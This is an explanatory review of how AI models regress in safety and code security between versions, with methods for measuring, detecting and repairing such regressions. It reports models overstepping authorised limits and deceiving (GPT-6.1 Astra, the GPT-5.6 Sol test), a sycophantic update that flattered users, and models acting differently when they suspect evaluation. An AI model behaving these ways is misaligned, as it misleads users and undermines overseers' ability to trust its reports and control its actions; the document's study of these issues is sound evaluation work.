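The two security measures can disagree. An old model might write 80 working programs in 100, of which 60 are secure, and a new one 96, of which 72 are secure. The new model writes 12 more secure programs but also 4 more insecure working ones, so the gap between the working and secure rates grows from 0.20 to 0.24. The conditional vulnerability rate is 25% for both. A programmer who keeps whatever passes functional tests faces the same risk per program as before, though more programs will pass.

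The score also depends on the number of attempts. If only two of a model's 100 programs for a task are secure, that task contributes 0.02 to func-sec@1 but about 0.75 to func-sec@50. Results for one attempt are closer to how people use these models, while results for 50 indicate whether a model can produce a secure solution at all.

### Seven families over three releases

In every family, the newest flagship wrote working and secure code more often than the first. No family closed the gap, which ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with one attempt. The table gives the change in the gap since each family's first flagship, in percentage points. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and "unclear" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

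| Family (first, middle and newest flagship) | Middle, 1 attempt | Newest, 1 attempt | Middle, 50 attempts | Newest, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro) | −6.5 | unclear | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Qwen (3, 3 Coder, 3.5) | unclear | −5.0 | +7.4 | unclear |
| DeepSeek (V3, V3.2, V4 Pro) | unclear | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
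| Z.ai (GLM 4.5, 4.7, 5.2) | unclear | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code) | unclear | −3.7 | +3.6 | unclear |
| MiniMax (M2.1, M2.5, M3) | unclear | −5.6 | unclear | −8.5 |

Google's result resembles the invented example. Its flagship models went from writing working code 69% of the time to 94%, and the rate of code that was both working and secure rose by about as many percentage points, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. Judging by that gap understates Google's progress. By these figures, about 44% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's working programs were insecure, compared with about 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

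Progress was also uneven. When models had 50 attempts, the gap widened at the middle release for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. The middle models apparently stopped producing any secure solution to some tasks, although their single attempts were no less secure on average. Comparing only the oldest and newest models would have missed this setback, but it would have affected a company that upgraded to the middle release.

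In 13 of 22 comparisons between a flagship model and a smaller, cheaper one from the same family, the gap did not differ significantly. In eight of the other nine, the cheaper model had a wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro with one attempt.

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran most of the open-weight models in their makers' own 8-bit versions, and the three Kimi models at 4 bits. They justify this with evidence that models compressed this way write working code about as well as the originals. Given Kadadekar's findings on refusals in compressed models, this is weak evidence that compression preserved security too. Comparisons between the Kimi models should be fairly reliable, since all three ran at the same precision, but their absolute scores may not match those of the uncompressed models.

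### Weaknesses that came back

A model family can become more secure on average and still get worse on a particular weakness. This happened to OpenAI's models with out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory and may reveal whatever is stored there, such as a password. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never made this mistake in a working program, but OpenAI's newest models do. No other family ended up worse on this weakness than it began.

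Gemini 3.1 Pro brought back two mistakes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated. One is integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it and turns into a wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of this mistake among the newest models. The other is eval injection, in which a program runs a user's text as code.

In another case, the researchers identified what had changed in the code. Some tasks ask for a program that searches a text for whatever the user types. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones write code that treats the user's input as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns such as "any three digits followed by a letter". This makes the search more powerful, but a badly chosen pattern can take extremely long to run even on a short text, so a single user could exhaust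 the server's resources. The newer models seem to have become less secure here by adding a search feature the task did not need.

Cheaper models also regressed. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses the study examined most closely, and much less secure on at least four. Qwen 3 Coder, a flagship specialised for programming, was clearly the least secure model in its family on six of the 16, and the next release recovered on all six.

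Two weaknesses appeared in almost every version, so they hardly count as regressions. Nearly all models wrote programs that let users forge log entries or insert lines into a web server's reply by including line breaks in their input. GPT-5 was a partial exception, avoiding the second weakness in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's newest models lost some of that gain.

These findings about individual weaknesses are less certain than the overall trend. Several of the 31 types were tested with only one or two tasks. A hundred attempts at one task give a precise measure of a model's performance on that task, but little evidence of how it would handle the same weakness in a different program. The benchmark is also older than most of the models, so some may have been trained on its tasks. That could have inflated the improvements, but it is unlikely to explain why a newer model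 got worse.

### An earlier study with a gloomier conclusion

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, had already used the same benchmark on 12 models, four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They introduced the gap and the conditional vulnerability rate that the later study adopted. They collected ten programs per task, 14,280 in total. With ten attempts, the gap for the newest versions was 10% for GPT, 17.7% for Claude and 25.2% for Llama.

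The researchers concluded that proprietary models were improving only marginally and open-weight ones not at all. This understates their own results for proprietary models. They said the gap narrowed by about five percentage points, which matches the single step from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, but over the whole period it narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude.

The only evidence for the second half is Llama, whose gap did not change significantly. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that all five open-weight families they tested narrowed the gap by at least one measure, so the lack of significant change seems specific to Llama. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was about as wide as the one reported for Llama 4 Scout, so a company has no good reason to assume that a proprietary model will write safer code.

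The studies agree about out-of-bounds reads. Cannavale and colleagues found none in the working programs of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In GPT-5.2, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, every working program for these tasks had the flaw. They think newer models try to handle memory in more elaborate ways in C and C++, and make subtle errors that simpler code avoids. Their figures for slow regular expressions also agree with the other study, rising from zero in GPT-4o to 64% in GPT-4.1 and 75% in GPT-5.2.

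Because both studies used the same 119 tasks, their agreement confirms that newer models fail these particular tasks, but not that they handle memory worse in general. Cannavale's results for single weaknesses are mostly close to 0% or 100%, as expected if each depends on very few tasks. On integer overflow, GPT went from 0% to 100% with GPT-4o and back to 0% with GPT-4.1. A swing that large can easily happen when a new version handles one or two problems differently.

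### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Providers also compare versions before release, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one such comparison failed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem because many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

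By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the model's answers scores, called rewards, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model more likely to agree with users.

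The new version generally scored well on standard evaluations. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch.

That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on them. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even if users like the model.

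OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It was one of several major updates released under that name. Models can also change without a change of name for developers who use them through an API. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and others, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

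### Staying within authorised limits

Newer models increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, so their safety depends on whether they stay within the task they were given and report honestly on what they did, as well as on what they refuse to write. OpenAI's recent versions have both improved and regressed in these respects.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released with the model in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in real use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

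The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not meet that standard. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. People had expected the new version to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Training a model to need less help might also teach it to ask permission less often, but neither report establishes that this happened.

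Showing a regression requires both versions' results on the same test, so a model that misses a company's standard has not necessarily regressed. Still, the process worked better than it had for GPT-4o, because OpenAI found the fault before customers did and stopped the release. Seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the Astra version that followed.

### Why a comparison of versions can't identify the cause

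In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers start from a known checkpoint, change one thing and measure the result, but a new release rarely allows this. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that successive models in a family can differ in size, in specialisation for code and in whether they reason before answering. The models' training data and methods probably also differ, and for proprietary models nobody outside the company knows how. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open why security is lost between versions.

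Both studies of code mention the finding by Qi and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. That may partly explain why a new version makes mistakes that the old one avoided, but it can't be assumed. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and its predecessor had 671 billion, so it is not simply the old model after further training. If it makes a mistake that the old model avoided, it may never have learnt to avoid that mistake, rather than having forgotten how.

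Comparing the two studies rules out some simple explanations for the improvement in security and the new memory errors. One is that GPT-5 reasons before answering, while GPT-4o answers directly. Cannavale and colleagues found both changes even with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched off. In their data, the memory errors had already appeared in GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason.

Size alone doesn't explain the changes. With 50 attempts, the gap narrowed from DeepSeek V3 to V3.2 but widened from GLM 4.5 to 4.7 and from Kimi K2 to K2.5, although the two models in each pair are the same size.

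Inspecting the code shows that the newest flagship models fail the search task because they use regular expressions, but not what in their training led them to do so. The training may have rewarded more general solutions, or the newer data may have contained more of them.

Outsiders may not know whether the model behind a hosted service has changed. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 refused more sensitive questions in June because OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. Further training or a separate filter could have had the same effect, and outsiders can't tell which it was from the answers alone.

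The developer is in a better position because it can train one version with a suspected change and another without it, but even this is hard when changes interact. OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments to GPT-4o separately, and each had looked beneficial. To find out which combination caused the sycophancy, it would have to train and test the combinations, and ten changes that can each be included or left out give 1,024 versions. A week after the launch, OpenAI could say only that each change may have played a part.

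## How to tell a real regression from noise

A tester has to establish that a regression is real before anyone looks for its cause. Suppose a team gives 500 harmful prompts to the old and new versions of a model, and the number of unsafe answers rises from 40 to 55. The new version may be less safe, or the increase may be due to chance in the sampling or labelling.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

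The team should first record the full configuration of each version. Everything except the part it means to test should stay the same, including the maximum answer length and the judge model.

The team then runs the same prompts on both versions and compares the verdicts prompt by prompt. A new failure is a prompt that the old version answered safely and the new one unsafely, and a repair is the reverse. A rise from 40 to 55 unsafe answers means 15 more new failures than repairs, which could be 20 new failures and 5 repairs, or 50 and 35.

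McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, treats these differently. If the two versions were equally safe, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b new failures and c repairs, b would average (b + c)/2, with a variance of (b + c)/4. Squaring the distance of b from that average and dividing by the variance gives

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test excludes prompts that got the same verdict both times, because they don't show which version is safer. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large among the remaining prompts if the versions were equally safe.

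| | 25 flips | 85 flips |
|---|---|---|
| New failures | 20 | 50 |
| Repairs | 5 | 35 |
| Unsafe both times | 35 | 5 |
| Safe both times | 440 | 410 |
| McNemar's statistic | 9.0 | 2.65 |
| p-value | about 0.003 | about 0.10 |
| 95% confidence interval for the rise, in points | 1.1 to 4.9 | −0.6 to 6.6 |

The regression is hard to attribute to luck with 25 flips, but could easily be luck with 85. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 40 out of 500 with 55 out of 500 would get a p-value of about 0.11 in both cases, and would miss the clear regression. When there are few flips, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. For 20 flips one way and 5 the other, it is 0.004.

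A p-value of 0.10 doesn't show that the update is harmless. The confidence interval comes from

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

where N is the number of prompts. With 85 flips, the data are compatible with a slight improvement and also with a rise of 6.6 percentage points. If the team can accept a rise of at most two points, it should decide so before testing and release the update only if the whole interval lies below two.

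### Negative flips and the noise floor

The negative flip rate is the share of all prompts that are new failures. In a set of 500 prompts, 20 new failures give a rate of 4%, and 50 give 10%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the measure for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Their example was photo software that makes new mistakes on a user's old pictures after an upgrade. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also use negative flips to measure regressions in language models.

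Negative flips occur even when the new model is no worse than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one image model that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips were split evenly between negative and positive, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in accuracy.

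Yan and colleagues therefore also used a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

The denominator is the negative flip rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. In the example it is 0.92 × 0.11, or 10.1%. The relative rate is about 0.4 with 20 new failures and 0.99 with 50. In the second case, which has 85 flips in total, the two versions fail on the same prompts hardly more often than they would by chance, which is odd if they share most of their weights. The most likely explanation is that most of the failures are unlucky samples rather than lasting weaknesses.

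The team can measure the noise by running the old version twice and counting how many prompts' results flip between the runs, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. If 80 prompts flip between those two runs, 85 flips between the old and new versions is unremarkable.

Greedy decoding removes most of this noise, but it tests only the most likely answer. If the product samples its answers, it is better to sample perhaps ten answers to each prompt from each version, then subtract the old version's share of unsafe answers from the new version's for each prompt. The average of these 500 differences is the estimated change, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √500. The team shouldn't treat the ten answers to a prompt as independent trials. Failures cluster on certain prompts, so 5,000 answers to 500 prompts carry less information than answers to 5,000 different prompts.

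### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on how small a change the team wants to detect and on how many verdicts flip. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

N ≈ 7.85 × f / δ²

where δ is the rise and f is the share of prompts that flip in either direction. To detect a rise of three percentage points, the team needs about 440 prompts if 5% of verdicts flip and about 1,500 if 17% do, as in the example with 85 flips. To detect a rise of one point with 5% flipping, it needs about 3,900. Reducing random flips can therefore be as useful as writing more prompts.

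A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gives no unsafe answers in 440 independent trials is (1 − p)^440. That chance is 5% when p is 0.68%, so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.68% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests would give about 6,800 unsafe answers.

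The calculation is also valid only if the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will ask. If users phrase their requests differently from the people who wrote the test, the true rate could be higher than 0.7%.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular checkpoints, which is the comparison a company needs before it releases one of them. To support a claim about a method, such as "training on Dolly weakens refusals", researchers also have to account for random variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues measured how much this variation affects results.

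The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from versions of Alpaca or Dolly without safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They tested every checkpoint on the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench. The harmfulness score was the share of requests that the model fulfilled, according to a judge model.

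In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four epochs on Dolly, a difference of about 40 prompts. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap reflects chance in both training and sampling. A team comparing two methods with only one trained model each could mistake a gap of this size for proof that one method was safer.

Fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness score for both models on both datasets. Temperature had a less consistent effect. Llama's average score was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than with greedy decoding, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one training run might have found the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no discernible difference.

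In another experiment, they kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Training Llama on these answers did far less harm to its safety. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the original after one epoch and slightly less safe by the end. Because the training method was otherwise the same, they concluded that most of the harm came from new content in the answers rather than from LoRA or the 4-bit weights used in training.

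It is unclear whether Fraser and colleagues started from instruction-tuned or pretrained models. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions, which Meta and Mistral publish separately. If the experiment used the pretrained versions, the models had little or no safety training to lose. The rising scores would then partly reflect the models learning to follow instructions in general, and training on a model's own rambling answers would teach it little about that. The variation between seeds would still be a useful warning, but the experiment would be weak evidence about whether fine-tuning removes refusals.

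This might also help explain why their scores stayed high or kept rising over five epochs, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often recovered. The two groups also used different measures of safety.

In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after training on the same datasets through the company's fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had built in extra safeguards. A result from such a service reflects both the model and any safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

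### Errors in the labels

A change of judge model can look like a change in safety. Suppose that the old and new versions of a model each give 40 unsafe answers to 500 prompts. The old judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones, about 45 in total. The new judge also flags 90% of the unsafe answers but 5% of the safe ones, about 59 in total. The apparent rise of 14 is nearly as large as the one in the original example, though the number of unsafe answers hasn't changed. A team that replaces its judge should therefore use the new one to relabel the old version's answers, which is possible only if the team has kept them.

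Even when the same judge scores every version, it may make different errors on each one, as Llama Guard did when fine-tuned models began to answer with single letters.

Random labelling errors tend to hide regressions. If a judge mislabels 5% of answers at random, it will produce about 48 flips in 500 prompts between two versions that are equally safe on every prompt. In the example with 20 new failures and 5 repairs, such errors would raise the total from 25 flips to about 68 and lower McNemar's statistic from 9.0 to about 2.7, making a clear regression look like chance variation.

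Error rates of this size are realistic. The SORRY-Bench judge agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If half the answers fulfil the request, a kappa of 0.81 means the judge and the humans disagree on nearly one answer in ten, or about 42 of the 440. Fraser and colleagues ran this judge with 4-bit weights, which could have changed some of its verdicts.

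People can correct much of this by rereading the flips, as a student did with some flips in Hua and colleagues' study of quantisation. Ideally, the readers shouldn't know which version wrote each answer. Reading 68 pairs takes far less time than reading 1,000 answers. The readers should also check a random sample of prompts that didn't flip, in case the judge missed real changes.

A judge can score one version accurately and still miss a change. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests from HarmBench in their original wording and with various framings. For the original wording, average compliance was 18.0% according to a judge model and 17.9% according to a keyword search. When the prompt described the situation as real, the judge model's figure fell to 12.2%, while the keyword search's figure barely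 changed, at 17.3%. A team that had validated the keyword search on the original wording would have had no reason to distrust it.

Even accurate labels may not measure how harmful an answer is. Fraser and colleagues also used Google's Perspective API to score the toxicity of answers to prompts about hate speech. As they trained Llama on Dolly for longer, it fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of its answers barely rose. When a user asked for insults to use against a relative, one Llama model replied with a bland remark about the economy. The judge counted this as fulfilling the request, although it scored only 0.04 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral's reply to the same prompt was a list of insults that scored 0.90.

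Whole benchmarks can similarly give conflicting results, as HarmBench and AdvBench did for one of Seth and colleagues' medical models. The team has to read answers from both to work out whether the prompts or the labels account for the difference, because averaging the results won't show this.

### Groups, averages and repeated tests

After the overall comparison, the team should look at subgroups. Suppose 50 of the 500 prompts concern self-harm, and 12 of the 20 new failures and none of the repairs fall in that group. The rate of unsafe answers has risen by 3 percentage points overall but by 24 points on self-harm. The exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005, so the rise on self-harm is very unlikely to be chance if the team chose that group in advance.

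Averages over models can also hide changes in individual models. When Nayan and colleagues presented harmful requests as hypothetical, average compliance across the 35 models rose by only 0.1 points, but Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30.1 points.

A team that checks enough categories will see an apparent regression in one of them by chance. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories. If the test for each category has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%.

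The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 44 categories, each p-value would have to be below 0.0011. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts in each category, so even ten new failures would give a p-value of 0.002, which is too high to confirm a regression in any single category. A team that cares about self-harm should choose that category before the test and write many more prompts for it.

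A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. Nayan and colleagues used it with McNemar's test on 140 combinations of model and framing. They found 21 significant changes using the judge model's labels but only one using the keyword labels. Without any correction, about seven of the 140 would be expected to look significant by chance.

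Choosing among many candidate versions causes a similar problem. If a team tests 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the fewest unsafe answers, that checkpoint probably did well partly by chance. Its score on those prompts will then overstate its safety, so the team needs to test it again on new prompts to get a fair estimate.

### Prompts that leak into training

Many safety tests are public, so their prompts can end up in a later model's training data. A new version may then refuse those exact requests without becoming safer in general, and its good score could hide a regression on other requests. This can happen by accident if a developer collects safety examples from the web that include some from the test.

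The usual check for leaked test prompts is to write new ones on the same subjects and of similar difficulty. If the new version does much better than the old one on the public prompts but not on the new ones, a leak is a likely explanation, though the new prompts may also be harder in some way nobody noticed. Keeping part of the test private from the start makes the comparison more reliable, as long as nobody trains on that part.

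### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. In 96% of runs in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

If two versions of a model differ in how often they treat prompts as tests, a comparison can be distorted even when both get the same prompts. Suppose both versions give unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts they treat as tests and 10% of the rest. If the old version treats 20% of prompts as tests, its overall rate is 8.8%. If the new version treats 80% as tests, its rate is 5.2%. The new version looks safer, but both would give unsafe answers 10% of the time to users who don't seem to be testing them.

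A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the other episodes. Suspicion may not explain the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may be the easiest both to recognise as tests and to refuse. In one episode, a model wrote that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then poured the liquid.

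Nayan and colleagues have better evidence about cause and effect, because they changed only the framing of each request. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. These results don't support the rule that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Either kind of reminder may just make a model more cautious. The models they tested had at most 32 billion weights, and many were poor at telling tests from real conversations, so larger models may react differently.

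*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how much these choices made the model look safer or less safe. Without that information, outsiders can't correct for the effect when they compare versions.

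A tester can record how often each version mentions being tested and compare the results for answers with and without such remarks. Prompts based on real conversations, with personal details removed, should also look less like tests. Neither method detects when a model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Detecting unannounced changes

All these comparisons require the tester to know when the model changed. Customers who use a model through an API often don't know, but they can collect answers at different times and test whether the answers come from the same distribution.

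Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia, asked a model to continue each one, and sampled about ten continuations per passage from the API and from a reference copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

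D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

Suppose two continuations from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If continuations from different sources also match at 12, the distance D is zero. If they match at only 9, D is 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool all the continuations, divide them at random into two sets many times and recalculate D each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which D is at least 6.

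In trials with known changes, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, the test typically detected the change 77.4% of the time. It also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on code, even though the test passages came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% significance level, one or two false alarms would be normal, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

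Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method for services that reveal token probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of batching and differences between servers, so a single change proves nothing. The method averages each token's value over many requests and compares the averages from two periods:

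S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

Here ā_i is the average for token i, and n is the number of tokens. Random reshuffling gives the p-value, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

In tests on small models with known changes, this method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect because it changed the weights much less. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

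Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes.

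The method needs token probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. It also can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. For services that return only text, *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of the answers over time, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to detect changes from the first token alone.

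None of these methods measures safety. A move to different hardware could trigger an alarm without affecting refusals, and a test built on Wikipedia passages might miss a change that mainly affects how the model handles dangerous requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on services that resell access to well-known models, included harmful prompts from AdvBench in part of its comparison. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sent. An alarm is best used as a reason to rerun the safety tests.

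### Why passing today can't guarantee safety after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test based only on a model's current answers can also cover its later updates.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model with weights θ passes if it never gives the forbidden answer to any of these requests. The model then takes one training step on a dataset V:

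θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

L is the training loss, and α is the size of the step. The model is robust if it still passes after this step, whatever α is. Bakman and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, a model can pass before the step and fail after it, even if V is entirely harmless. They also proved that a tester who sees only the answers can't rule this out, even with unlimited questions. This is because different sets of weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to further training.

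To show that a single training step can undo most of a language model's safe behavior, researchers deliberately built fragile versions of two small chat models and trained them for one step on 32 Alpaca examples. The fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B answered 95.4% of AdvBench requests safely before the step and 8.5% after it, while the ordinary version went from 97.5% to 97.3%. After a step on school mathematics instead, the fragile version still answered 92.3% safely.

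The proof shows that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after an update, but they may still help predict it. In the experiments, the fragile models' answers differed somewhat from the ordinary models' answers, so Bakman and colleagues accept that thorough enough testing might have exposed them. The stability of the ordinary models is only mildly reassuring, because real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and harmless data has often weakened refusals over that many steps. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models that fail after a single step, and nobody knows how common such models are.

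## Preventing, repairing and retesting

A team's options for handling a regression depend on how much of the system it controls. A company that runs its own fine-tuning can change the training data or the method. A company that downloads a finished model can edit its weights, while the customer of a hosted service can usually only change prompts, add filters or switch to another version. Researchers have proposed more than thirty remedies, but the published results are hard to compare because, as Seth and colleagues point out, each remedy has typically been tested on a different damaged model with a different judge.

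### Choosing data under a drift budget

The earliest remedy is to pick training examples that do little damage. To use *SAFE-DRIFT*, a team supplies a large pool of possible examples, a small set that represents the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should go on behaving as before. Drift here means the average KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to the reference prompts. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, it is roughly ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix calculated on those prompts. The method looks for the change that helps the task most without exceeding a drift budget ρ:

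maximise −gᵀΔθ, subject to ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the gradient of the task's loss, and ε caps the overall size of the change. When both limits bind, the best change is proportional to

−(F + aI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix and a is a positive number that depends on the two limits. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, this formula divides the task gradient by λ + a. Suppose the task pulls equally hard in two directions with eigenvalues of 25 and 1, and a is 1. The formula divides the first pull by 26 and the second by 2, so the model should move 13 times as far in the direction that costs less drift.

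The software then selects examples that would produce roughly this change. It calculates a gradient for every candidate and adds examples one at a time, so that a single training step on the whole selection comes as close as possible to the ideal change. Billions of directions would be unmanageable, so it uses a few hundred (640 in the coding experiment). The team then fine-tunes the model on the selection as usual.

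If the drift is D, the average probability of any chosen set of bad answers to the reference prompts can rise by at most √(D/2). A drift of 0.0002 allows a rise of at most one percentage point. The coding experiment used a budget of 0.00001, which would limit the rise to about 0.2 points if the approximation were exact. The medical experiment used a budget of 1, which guarantees almost nothing because it allows a rise of 71 points.

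The measured results were also better for code than for medicine. With *SAFE-DRIFT*, the code model kept nearly all of the programming improvement that random selection gave, and its stereotype score rose less. In medicine, random selection raised exam accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered a truthfulness score by 6.9. *SAFE-DRIFT* raised accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered truthfulness by 3.8, so it roughly halved both the benefit and the damage. A team might get a similar result by training for less time.

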